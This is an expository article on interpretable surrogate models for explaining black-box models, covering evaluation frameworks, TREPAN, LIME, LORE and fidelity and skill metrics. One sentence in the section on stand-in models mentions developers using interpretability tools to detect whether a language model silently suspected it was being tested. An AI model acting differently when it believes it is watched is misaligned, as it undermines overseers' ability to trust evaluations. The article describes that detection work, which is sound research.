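# Using interpretable surrogate models to evaluate explanations of black-box models

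## Background: judging explanations when no people are available

In machine learning, a surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that researchers fit to the outputs of a more complex model to explain it. Surrogates belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI models' behaviour understandable to the people who build, use or are responsible for them. The field has produced many kinds of explanation but has had much more trouble telling good ones from bad ones. The obvious test is to give people an explanation and see what they can do with it. Researchers rarely do this, and surrogates and other stand-in models now provide part of the evidence instead.

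### Black boxes, explanations and decision trees

A black box is a model whose workings are hidden or too complex to follow. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a graduate admissions committee that accepts or rejects applicants. Future applicants want to know the committee's rule, but they can only study past applications and decisions. Some models are similarly hidden because their owners keep them private. Others can be inspected but are still too complex to follow. For example, a random forest, a common model for tabular data, combines the predictions of many decision trees. Anyone with access can print every tree, but nobody can keep several hundred in mind at once.

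An explanation relates a model's prediction to the features of its input, such as an applicant's grades or the words of a review, in a way that a person can understand. One common form is the feature attribution, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to a single prediction. If a model classifies a film review as negative, an attribution method might give the highest scores to "poorly acted" and "slow-moving".

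Attribution methods often disagree. Pruthi and colleagues compared seven of them on a sentiment task, using the 10% of words that each method scored highest. Any two methods shared between 11% and 49% of these words, while a random selection would share about 10% with any method. A reader could therefore get largely different explanations of the same prediction from different methods. At least some of those explanations must describe the model poorly, and the reader cannot tell which by looking at them.

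A decision tree is a different kind of explanation because it is also a working model. Each internal node tests one feature, each branch corresponds to a result of the test, and each leaf holds an answer. Oregon State University's *Exploration 3.5*, a course page, uses a small tree that predicts whether a day is good for tennis. On a sunny day with normal humidity, the path starts at the top node, or root, which tests the weather outlook, then passes through a node that tests humidity and ends at a leaf marked "Yes". The path gives a complete reason for the answer, which is that the day is good for tennis because the outlook is sunny and the humidity is normal. The reader can also see that wind had no part in the decision. *On The Stability of Interpretable Models* (2018) likewise defines the explanation in a tree as the tests on the path from root to leaf, joined by "and".

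The depth of a tree is the number of tests on its longest path. Depth matters because two-way tests can double a tree's width at every level, so a tree of depth 2 has at most four leaves, but one of depth 10 can have 1,024. *Succinct Explanations With Cascading Decision Trees* (2020) repeats an older warning that trees can grow "so large that no human can understand them".

When a tree itself makes the decisions, reading it shows exactly how they are made. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call such models interpretable and distinguish them from post-hoc explanations, which researchers add to an existing model. A surrogate tree is post-hoc. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, define a surrogate as an interpretable prediction model that approximates a complex one. Researchers usually train it on the black box's predictions instead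 of the true outcomes. For example, an applicant could make a surrogate of the admissions committee by building a small tree from its past decisions, without considering whether the admitted students later did well.

A global surrogate is meant to imitate the black box over all its inputs, and a local surrogate only near one input. Either is worth reading only if its fidelity is high. Fidelity is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the black box's on a stated set of inputs. If the applicant's tree gives the committee's answer on 93 of 100 files, its fidelity is 93% on those files, but it might be much lower on files from another country or decade. The inputs used to measure fidelity, together with their relative frequencies, form the evaluation distribution. Fidelity differs from accuracy, because a surrogate loses fidelity when it corrects the black box's mistakes. *ReasonX* (2026),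 a system for reasoning over decision trees, states that its conclusions carry over from a surrogate tree to the black box only on the assumption of high fidelity.

### Three levels of evaluation

Researchers evaluate a predictive model by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes, but they usually have no record of correct explanations against which to check explanations of a real model. In *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of an online textbook, Christoph Molnar writes that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations and that only simulated data offer something close to it.

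In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that evaluation in the field largely rested on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted the available evaluation methods by how much human involvement each requires, and this is the standard way of organising them.

In application-grounded evaluation, real people do the real task with the explanations. If an explanation is meant for doctors, doctors use it to make diagnoses, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors or learn new facts. Molnar's example is software that marks fractures in X-rays, which radiologists would test directly. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest measuring how much explanations written by people help others do the same task. They regard application-grounded evaluation as strong evidence because it directly tests what the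 system is meant to do.

Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. Lay volunteers can take part, so the pool of subjects is larger and the cost lower. In one design, volunteers see two explanations and choose the better one. In another, they receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. The second design measures simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the black box's outputs with the help of an explanation. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. Results from simplified tasks can be misleading, as Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*.

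Functionally grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. Instead, the researcher chooses a computable proxy for human judgement and scores explanations on it. Examples of proxies are the number of features in a linear model and the depth of a decision tree.

Doshi-Velez and Kim write that this third level is most appropriate once someone has validated the class of models or the regulariser with people, for instance in human-grounded experiments. (A regulariser is a penalty that pushes a model towards some property, such as using few features.) Both of the sample experiments they list assume that this has been done. One shows that a new algorithm predicts better within a model class that people have found interpretable in earlier experiments, and the other shows that a new model is sparser than its rivals, after human experiments have established that sparsity is desirable.

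Their example of a plausible proxy is the decision tree, which meets the condition less firmly than one might expect. They write that trees "have been considered interpretable in many situations", and cite a position paper for this. They also allow two exceptions, for methods that are not yet mature and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical. The first exception is wide, since nobody has yet validated a new method.

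In Molnar's example, the end users are known to understand decision trees, so tree depth can serve as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, with shorter trees scoring better. He adds that the short tree should still predict well, and not much worse than a larger tree. Without this constraint, the best score would go to a tree with no tests, which has depth zero and gives everyone the same answer. When the tree is a surrogate, the constraint applies to its fidelity to the black box. Molnar does not specify how large a drop is acceptable, so the person running the evaluation has to choose a limit.

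The score also needs more support than its premise provides. Evidence that people understand decision trees as a model class does not establish the penalty's assumptions that people understand a tree of depth 3 better than one of depth 5, and that depth captures the difference better than the number of leaves would. There is reason to doubt these assumptions, since several surveys cited by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) found that simple size measures correspond poorly to how comprehensible trees are. Doshi-Velez and Kim's phrase "models or regularizers" allows for claims about both the model class and the penalty.

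The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) is stricter than Doshi-Velez and Kim and holds that evaluation without people should only accompany human studies, because explainability depends on human understanding. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, instead uses "functionally grounded" to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the model. The difference in meaning matters for surrogates, which need both a readability score and a fidelity score. A computer can measure fidelity by running both models on ten thousand inputs and counting the matches, which no person could judge by eye. Readability depends on the reader, so the validation condition matters most when a computer scores it.

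### Why people are so often missing

Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that even a general experiment with human subjects takes time and money, and needs approval from an institutional review board, the committee that checks research on people for ethical problems. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, recorded the delay for one health-care study that went before 14 such boards. Investigators at the sites took 45 days on average to submit their applications, and the boards then took 14 days to approve them. They suggest that unclear definitions and differing readings of the rules caused the long wait before submission. A single-site experiment on explanations would probably take less time, but a researcher can compute an automatic score in an afternoon.

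Human studies are also hard to scale. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, quotes the observation that small parameter changes can generate thousands of different explanations, far faster than human studies could test them. It is also hard to tell good methods from bad with a small study. Pruthi and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which participants learned from only 16 or 32 examples each, and many of the differences between explanation methods were statistically insignificant. A model used in place of the participants can train on thousands of examples.

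Human studies have drawbacks besides their cost. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021) lists the subjectivity of human judgement alongside time and cost. The systematic review adds that people can confuse whether an explanation is correct with whether the prediction is correct. A reader who sees an obviously wrong prediction may mark down a faithful account of how the model reached it. For a method at an early stage, an automatic test can filter out explanations that misdescribe the model before they take up volunteers' time.

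Counts of published work differ a good deal, but they confirm that human studies are scarce. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large bibliographic database. Only 253 used terms that suggested human involvement, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported some form of human study. That figure is probably too low, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and paired words such as "human" and "user" with "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview" but not with "study". It would have missed an abstract that mentioned only "a user study". The authors respond to such concerns that even a tenfold error would bring the share to just 7%.

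Moshkovitz and colleagues used a different method and found that 11% of papers included user studies. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and its answers agreed with their own in 88% of a sample of 25. They also found that 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, or whether the explanation reflects the model. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 11.8% had run user studies, and 44.1% said a main difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. By either count of papers, most explanation methods are published with only computed scores as evidence.

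### What a stand-in model can replace

Evaluating an explanation involves a black box, the explanation itself and a reader. A simpler or more convenient model can replace any one of these, and the meaning of a good score depends on which one it replaces.

In the most familiar setup, the surrogate is the explanation. The researcher fits a small tree to the black box and scores the tree on fidelity and size, without human readers. Mairhöfer and colleagues, who compared 12 methods of interpreting random forests, concluded that matching the forest's predictions is not enough, because a surrogate can match them while relying on different variables. Such a surrogate lacks structural similarity, the use of the same features and splits as the black box. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found that local surrogates disagreed with a neural network about twice as much close to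 the input they were meant to explain as over the whole surrounding region, so a fidelity score depends heavily on where one measures it.

An evaluator can also replace the black box with a model simple enough that the correct explanation is known, then compare an explanation method's output with that explanation. This transparent model is a test case rather than a surrogate in the strict sense, because it doesn't imitate another model. It is useful because any error must come from the explanation method. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) centers on this point. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues ran such tests on 20 datasets and found that scores from two of the most popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, sometimes had little or negative correlation with the true scores. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Delaney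 and colleagues (2025) see limits in any comparison with ideal explanations and propose a method that doesn't need one.

The case for known-answer tests is strongest when there is no other way to check an explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives the example of developers who use interpretability tools to find out whether a language model suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. No one knows the true answer, so the paper proposes practising on questions of the same form whose answers an experimenter can find by changing the prompt and running the model again. The paper's main caveat, which also applies to transparent reference models, is that success on the test is informative only to the extent that the test cases resemble the real ones.

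Finally, a model can replace the human reader. A student model receives explanations, either in training or in a prompt, and tries to predict the black box's outputs. The explanations are scored by how much better it predicts than a student that didn't receive them. The student need not be interpretable, and many are large neural networks. Pruthi and colleagues withheld the explanations at test time so that they could not give the answer away, and found that different student models ranked attribution methods in moderately to highly similar orders. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 multimodal language models (models that handle images as well as text) on adaptations of five human studies and found that the models' rankings of explanations mostly agreed in direction with the human rankings. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and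 colleagues (2026) found that language models acting as the reader could score well by solving the classification task themselves, with the explanations changing few of their answers.

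## How a surrogate is fitted to a black box

Fitting a surrogate is ordinary supervised learning with the black box's outputs in place of the true outcomes. Methods differ mainly in which inputs they use, and that choice strongly affects what a reader can learn from the surrogate.

### The basic recipe

In a hypothetical example, a lender's black box uses three yes/no features of an applicant (high income, no debt and long employment) and approves the loan when at least two are true. All eight combinations are equally common. An outside analyst does not know the rule but can submit applications and see the decisions.

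The analyst first chooses inputs, which here can be all eight combinations, and queries the black box on each one. The black box's decisions serve as the labels. The analyst then fits a tree of limited size to these inputs and decisions. If the limit is one split, the algorithm tries each feature in turn and keeps the one that best separates approvals from rejections. High income does this as well as any other feature. The black box approves three of the four applicants who have a high income and rejects three of the four who don't. The resulting tree approves everyone with a high income and rejects everyone else.

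| High income | No debt | Long employment | Black box | One-split tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | no | no | reject | approve |
| no | yes | yes | approve | reject |
| no | yes | no | reject | reject |
| no | no | yes | reject | reject |
| no | no | no | reject | reject |

The tree matches the black box in six rows out of eight, a fidelity of 75%. It differs on the applicant who has only a high income and the one who has everything except a high income. A split on debt or employment would have scored the same, so the lender's behaviour gives no reason to prefer a split on income.

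The last step is to test the tree on inputs the analyst held back from fitting, since a tree can memorise the examples it was built from. The lender's eight rows are too few to hold any back, but real datasets are large enough. Renard, Woloszko and colleagues (2019), in *Concept Tree*, used monthly American economic data and a random forest that predicted whether unemployment had fallen since the month before. They divided the data into five parts. In each of five rounds, they trained the forest on four parts, fitted surrogates to the forest's predictions for those parts, and compared the surrogates with the forest on the remaining part. Surrogates of at most ten nodes agreed with the forest on 65% to 76% of the held-out data.

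Fitting a surrogate takes a few lines of code. The example in *ReasonX* trains a small neural network, collects its predictions on the training data and fits a tree of depth 3 or less to them. Mairhöfer and colleagues call this kind of fitting "oracle coaching", where the oracle is the black box that supplies the predictions. If the black box is a random forest, an analyst can also represent it with a single tree, either one chosen from the forest or a new one.

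Most tree algorithms are greedy: they choose the best split at the root, then the best split within each branch, and never revisit earlier choices. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) attributes this to the difficulty of finding the best possible tree, an NP-complete problem that no known method solves in polynomial time. Faster computers have nevertheless encouraged researchers to write exact algorithms, which do find the best tree. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that these algorithms could also fit surrogates if given the black box's outputs as labels. The same survey cites Vidal and Schiffer (2020), who showed that a single tree can reproduce any random forest exactly. However, that tree may be too large to read.

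*On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* (2018), a guide for practitioners, says that simple fitting with cross-validation is often enough for everyday use. It advises always reporting an error measure, because there are few theoretical guarantees that a shallow tree matches the model it imitates. It also says that practitioners treat features that appear high up and often in such trees as important, and features directly above or below one another as interacting. Read this way, the lender's one-split tree would show income as the only important feature.

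### TREPAN

An ordinary tree algorithm has less data for each split as the tree gets deeper. If a thousand examples divide evenly at every split, about 30 reach each node after five levels, and the algorithm must use those 30 to choose the next split. A surrogate can avoid this problem because the black box will label as many new inputs as the analyst submits. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents TREPAN, an algorithm built around this advantage. Craven and Shavlik designed it for neural networks, but it needs only a model's outputs, so it also works on other black boxes.

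TREPAN starts with the network's training examples, relabelled with the network's own outputs. Before choosing a split at a node, it counts the examples that reach the node and generates more if there are fewer than a set minimum, which was 1,000 in the original experiments. Every generated input must satisfy the tests on the path from the root to that node. If the path requires a high income, for example, all the new applicants have one, and TREPAN draws their other features at random according to how often each value occurs in the training data.

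Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, argues against drawing TREPAN's inputs uniformly from all possible inputs, because a small tree often cannot match a network everywhere and should match it best where real cases are likely. However, TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of employment. To reduce this problem, it re-estimates the feature distributions from the examples at a node whenever those examples are distributed significantly differently from the ones higher in the tree.

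TREPAN also splits on m-of-n tests, which list n conditions and pass any input that meets at least m of them. The lender's rule is a single such test, 2-of-{high income, no debt, long employment}, but a tree that tests one feature at a time needs five splits to reproduce it.

To find such a test, TREPAN starts from the best single condition and adds others, each time either keeping m the same or raising it by one. It searches for the test with the highest information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the black box's answer. For the lender, "high income" alone gains 0.19 bits out of a possible 1. Accepting either "high income" or "no debt" gains 0.31. Adding "long employment" and raising m to 2 brings the gain to the full bit, because the test then always matches the lender's answer.

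A tree with fewer nodes is not always easier to read. Renard and colleagues point out that a reader of an m-of-n test has to think about many combinations of conditions at once, and may find it even harder to picture what failing the test means. In their method, each test can combine only features from one related group, such as labour-market figures.

The order in which TREPAN grows the tree is unusual too. Most algorithms finish one branch before they start on the next, but TREPAN keeps a queue of leaves and expands the one with the highest value of

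f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)).

Here reach(n) is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at node n, and fidelity(n) is the fraction of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The product reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)) is the share of all inputs that arrive at the node and on which the tree disagrees with the network, so it is the most that expanding the node could add to the tree's overall fidelity. In the lender's one-split tree, half the applicants reach each leaf and the tree agrees with the network on about 75% of them, so both leaves score 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. TREPAN does not expand a node once it is very likely that the network gives all inputs there the same answer, and it stops growing the tree at the user's size limit.

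Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard tree algorithm that learned from the true labels. They limited TREPAN to 15 internal nodes.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 | Internal nodes, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
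| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Party from voting record | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

On every task the surrogate predicted the true outcomes better than the C4.5 tree did, although it had learned only from the network's outputs. The difference was statistically significant on all tasks except promoters. Node counts understate the size of TREPAN's trees, since an m-of-n test counts as one node however many conditions it lists. By number of conditions, TREPAN's trees are still much smaller for protein-coding DNA (36 against 155), but about twice as large for promoters (23.8 against 11.2) and slightly larger on the other two tasks.

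In the thesis, Craven removed parts of the algorithm one at a time and compared the results on six tasks. Trees with m-of-n tests usually had higher fidelity than trees with the same number of nodes but without such tests. Growing the tree best node first made little difference to fidelity, though it lets the user stop at any size. Generated queries clearly helped on three tasks, and drawing them uniformly made the trees considerably worse on three. But on the diagnosis of telephone faults, removing the generated queries raised fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%. The features in that task depend on one another, and TREPAN had produced misleading samples by drawing each feature's value separately. Extra queries therefore help only if they resemble the inputs the surrogate will be judged on.

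### Active sampling and a test with readers

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) also make new queries at every node, but they model the inputs differently. They fit a mixture of Gaussians (overlapping bell-shaped clusters) to the training data. Features are independent within each cluster but not across the whole mixture, so the model can capture some of the dependence between features that is lost when each feature is drawn separately.

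To split a leaf, the algorithm draws n new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to that leaf. Each test cuts the clusters off at a value of one feature, so the algorithm can sample directly from what remains. An earlier method, born-again trees, drew inputs from the whole distribution and discarded those that failed the tests. Almost every input fails deep in a tree, so that method could add few new examples there.

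The black box labels the new inputs, and the algorithm splits them on the feature and threshold that most reduce Gini impurity. A group's impurity is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each answer. After a split, the algorithm averages the groups' impurities, weighting each by the fraction of inputs in that group. Before any split, half the lender's decisions are approvals, so the impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Splitting on income lowers the weighted average to 0.375.

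As n grows, the tree provably approaches the one that the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited samples. The proof assumes that every node has a unique best split, and the lender's three-way tie violates this assumption. The proof also doesn't bound how far the unlimited-sample tree is from the black box, so the surrogate's fidelity has to be measured experimentally.

In those experiments the method had higher fidelity than CART, a standard tree algorithm, on all 12 combinations of dataset and black box. Fidelity was measured here by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed cases against false alarms. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.970 against 0.967 for a random forest that classified skin diseases. The margin was much wider for a forest trained on prostate cancer data, at 0.900 against 0.818. On the two main benchmarks, a diabetes-risk forest and a controller that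 balances a pole on a cart, the method beat CART and born-again trees at every tree size. Its trees also varied less between runs. With 20,000 samples per split, 67% of corresponding nodes were identical on average, compared with 25% for born-again trees.

Bastani and colleagues also tested whether people could read the results, using 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. For the diabetes forest, the students answered questions about a 31-node tree and a rule list (a chain of if-then-else statements). They had to say, for example, whether the model would put a certain patient at high risk and which group a stop-smoking programme should target. They were more accurate with the tree (p = 0.02), although it was much larger. With the tree, 91% correctly identified which part of the model applied to patients on arthritis medication, compared with 65% with the rule list. For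 the pole-balancing controller, the students did about as well with a 15-node tree as with a set of independent rules.

These scores measure how well people read the surrogate, but someone who understands it perfectly can still be misled about the black box. The authors therefore computed the forest's answers to four of the five diabetes questions. The correct answers from the tree matched the forest's on all four, and those from the rule list matched on three. Four questions are a small sample, and machine learning students are probably better at reading trees than patients or most doctors.

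The diabetes tree also rated patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had certain other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician knew of no medical connection, but suggested that these patients had seen a doctor recently and might already have received advice on preventing diabetes. The authors confirmed that the pattern was in both the forest and the data. A hospital that relied on the forest might have withdrawn preventive care from patients who needed it.

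Queries need not follow a fixed algorithm. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model sent inputs to clinical prediction models through a calculator tool and then produced a surrogate of each. A typical run took 16 minutes and 12 calls to the tool. The language model's surrogates were more faithful than the analyst's for 28 of the 32 models, as measured by R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that a surrogate accounts for. The language model's surrogates were least faithful for neural networks, where the average R² was still 0.923.

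### The local recipe: LIME

A black box may behave more simply around one input than it does overall, and local surrogates take advantage of this. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known local surrogate method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), for text, images and tables.

Suppose that a black box has classified a film review as negative. LIME first describes the review in terms that a person can follow, such as which words are present, even if the black box works with something more complicated. It then makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random and queries the black box on each. Copies that are closer to the original get more weight. Finally, LIME fits a linear model that uses only a few words, and the model's coefficients are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for

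ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ].

In this formula x is the input to explain, f is the black box, and g is a candidate surrogate from a class G of readable models. L is the local loss, which is large when g imitates f badly near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features in a linear model. The function π_x measures closeness to x. For linear surrogates, the local loss is

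L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

The sum runs over the altered copies. The black box takes the full form of each copy, z, and the surrogate takes z′, a list of the words still present. D is a distance, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls as copies become less like the original.

In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues replace the gradual penalty with a hard limit, so Ω is zero for up to K features and infinite beyond that. Because finding the best K features exactly would take too long, they select features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

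"Why Should I Trust You?" illustrates a useful explanation with a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

Fitting can fail in two ways that more samples would not fix. First, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a list of image regions cannot express the reason. Second, if the black box is strongly non-linear even close to x, no linear model will fit it there. Measuring the fit can reveal the second failure. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning* applies LIME to a model trained on simulated data in which some features are noise. R² was 0.72 for one prediction, 0.57 for another and 0.40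 for a third, where LIME attributed the largest contribution to a noise feature.

A local surrogate can also be a tree. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) proposes LORE, a method that fits a tree to a neighbourhood of inputs similar to x. A genetic algorithm searches for these inputs by repeatedly combining and altering candidates and keeping the best ones. The goal is for half of them to get the same answer as x and half the opposite answer, so that the tree has examples of both.

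The explanation then consists of the path that x follows through the tree and a set of counterfactual rules, which are the paths to the opposite answer that require the fewest changes. In the paper's example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car is refused a loan of 10,000. The rule is that the lender refuses applicants aged 25 or under who have no job and want more than 5,000. The counterfactuals are that it would lend to someone over 25 who wanted 5,000 or less, or to someone with a clerical job and a car.

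A linear fit would instead give age, job, amount and car one coefficient each. This makes the features' influence easy to compare, but the coefficients contain no thresholds and cannot show that a job helps only in combination with a car. The tree can show both, but its rule does not show which condition matters most.

### What the neighbourhood does to the explanation

The lender example shows how much the surrogate's coefficients depend on the choice of neighbourhood. The black box approves an applicant with a high income, no debt and short employment. If all eight combinations of features have equal weight, the best linear fit gives each feature a coefficient of 0.5, for this applicant and any other. If the weight instead falls by a factor of nine for each feature that differs from the applicant's (a kernel width of about 0.67), the coefficients become 0.82 for income, 0.82 for debt and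 0.18 for employment. They approach 1, 1 and 0 as the neighbourhood shrinks further.

All of these fits are correct for their own neighbourhoods. The widest one describes how the lender treats applicants in general, and the narrowest shows which single changes would make the lender reject this applicant. A tree fitted only to the applicant and the three nearest combinations would give the rule "approve if income is high and there is no debt". The rule is right in all four cases, but it wrongly rejects a more distant applicant without a high income who has long employment and no debt.

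On real data the analyst cannot list every combination, and a method may use a wider neighbourhood than its name suggests. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) explain that for tables LIME samples from across the whole dataset and uses only the weights to make the fit local. They trained a random forest on two interlocking crescents of points and plotted LIME's linear boundaries for three inputs. The lines had similar slopes even though the forest's boundary ran in a different direction near each input, so LIME had partly reproduced the boundary's overall shape.

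Their alternative first searches outwards from x for the nearest input that gets a different answer. It then samples evenly from a ball around that point and fits the surrogate there, so the samples probably include both answers. In a small region around the inputs to explain, average fidelity rose from 0.67 to 0.85 on a credit dataset and from 0.64 to 0.79 on a news dataset. Narrowing LIME's kernel raised it only to 0.70 and 0.67. The new method did best on all five datasets, but the comparison somewhat favours it because it was designed to match the nearest boundary.

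*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys dozens of further variants. Some change the sampling, others set the kernel width automatically, and several replace the linear model with a tree. Half of the methods have no public code, and many papers compare their variant only with the original LIME, so there is little evidence about which variant works best.

A single ranking may not be possible, because the methods do not all describe the same thing. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) compared the neighbourhoods of six methods for the same prediction and found them very different. KernelSHAP, for example, fits a weighted linear model to the black box's expected outputs when some features keep their values and the others vary. KernelSHAP and LIME gave conflicting explanations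 for one prediction on census data.

Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that the analyst should decide what the explanation is for before choosing a neighbourhood. A customer refused credit by a bank may want to know how they differ from similar customers who got it, which calls for samples near the closest boundary. A regulator checking the same model for discrimination needs to know how it treats whole groups of applicants, and samples around one customer would cover too few of those applicants.

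## Measuring how closely a surrogate matches the black box

A fidelity score measures how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's, averaged over the evaluation distribution. The right way to compare the outputs depends on whether they are decisions, amounts or probabilities. The score also needs a baseline, because a surrogate that has learned nothing can still agree with the black box most of the time.

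### Label agreement, R-squared and squared disagreement

Label agreement is the share of inputs on which the surrogate g and the black box f give the same answer:

agreement = (number of inputs with g(x) = f(x)) / (number of inputs).

The share of inputs on which the surrogate and the black box agree is a suitable measure when users see only a decision, such as "approve" or "reject", but it gives every disagreement the same weight even though some do more harm than others. An applicant who relies on a surrogate's rule is worse off if the rule predicts approval and the lender then refuses the loan. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) counts only errors of this kind. It uses each explanation of a positive decision as a rule and measures the false positive rate, the share of the model's negative decisions that fit the rule. LIME's explanations had rates of 19.78%, 15.71%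 and 3.33% on three credit datasets, while the other methods compared all had rates of zero.

When the black box outputs an amount, such as a price or a risk score, exact matches are rare and the size of the error matters. The usual measure is R², computed against the black box's outputs:

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)².

Both sums run over the evaluation inputs, and f̄ is the black box's average output on them. An R² of 1 means an exact match, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than always predicting that average. The units cancel, so an analyst can compare a surrogate of a house-price model with one of a blood-pressure model. But R² depends on how much the black box's outputs vary. When houses are very similar, their predicted prices barely differ, and an error of a few hundred dollars can produce a low R². For houses across a whole country, the same R² might allow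 errors of tens of thousands of dollars, so the typical error in dollars is worth reporting as well.

Many classifiers output a probability and turn it into a decision by applying a threshold, usually 0.5. Label agreement discards the probability. If the black box gives an applicant a 0.51 chance of repaying and the surrogate gives 0.99, the labels agree. If the surrogate gives 0.49, they disagree, although the two models are almost identical. Burger therefore measures the average squared difference between the probabilities:

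D_μ(g, f) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²].

Here X is an input drawn from the evaluation distribution μ, and E is the average over such inputs. Lower disagreement means higher fidelity. The disagreement is 0.2304 for the surrogate that gives 0.99 and 0.0004 for the one that gives 0.49.

Squared disagreement can also be interpreted as forecasting error. The Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Suppose the black box gives a probability of 0.7 and this is the true chance. Forecasting 0.7 then has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and a surrogate's forecast of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25. The difference is 0.04, which equals (0.7 − 0.5)². Squared disagreement is therefore the extra forecasting error expected from using the surrogate in place of the black box, if the black box's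 probabilities are correct.

This interpretation requires the surrogate to output probabilities too. A linear surrogate, such as LIME's, can give values below 0 or above 1. In one of Burger's experiments, 18% of the outputs from surrogates fitted with LIME's own sampling were outside that range. An analyst can still average the squared differences, but the average is no longer a comparison of two forecasts.

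### Baselines and skill

If a lender rejects 95% of applicants, a surrogate that rejects everyone agrees with the lender 95% of the time, even though it is wrong about every approval and can't show applicants how to get a loan. One remedy is to measure agreement separately for rejections and approvals, on which this surrogate would score 100% and 0%. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists this method for unbalanced data in its online catalogue of metrics.

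Another remedy is to measure how much the surrogate improves on a simple reference predictor. Forecasters have long used such skill scores, and Burger adapts them to surrogates as Target-Model Skill:

TMS_μ(g; r) = 1 − D_μ(g, f) / D_μ(r, f).

The reference predictor r is compared with the same black box on the same inputs. A skill of 1 means the surrogate matches the black box exactly, 0 means it does as well as the reference, and a negative value means it does worse. If the reference matches the black box perfectly, the score is undefined.

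The ratio also works with other losses, including the share of inputs on which two models give different labels. In the lending example, the one-split tree on income agrees with the lender in 6 of 8 cases (75%), and a constant answer of "approve" agrees in 4 of 8 (50%). The losses are 0.25 and 0.5, so the tree's skill is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, which means it removes half of the disagreement left by the constant answer. For the lender that rejects 95% of applicants, a surrogate with 96% agreement would have a skill of only 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 0.2.

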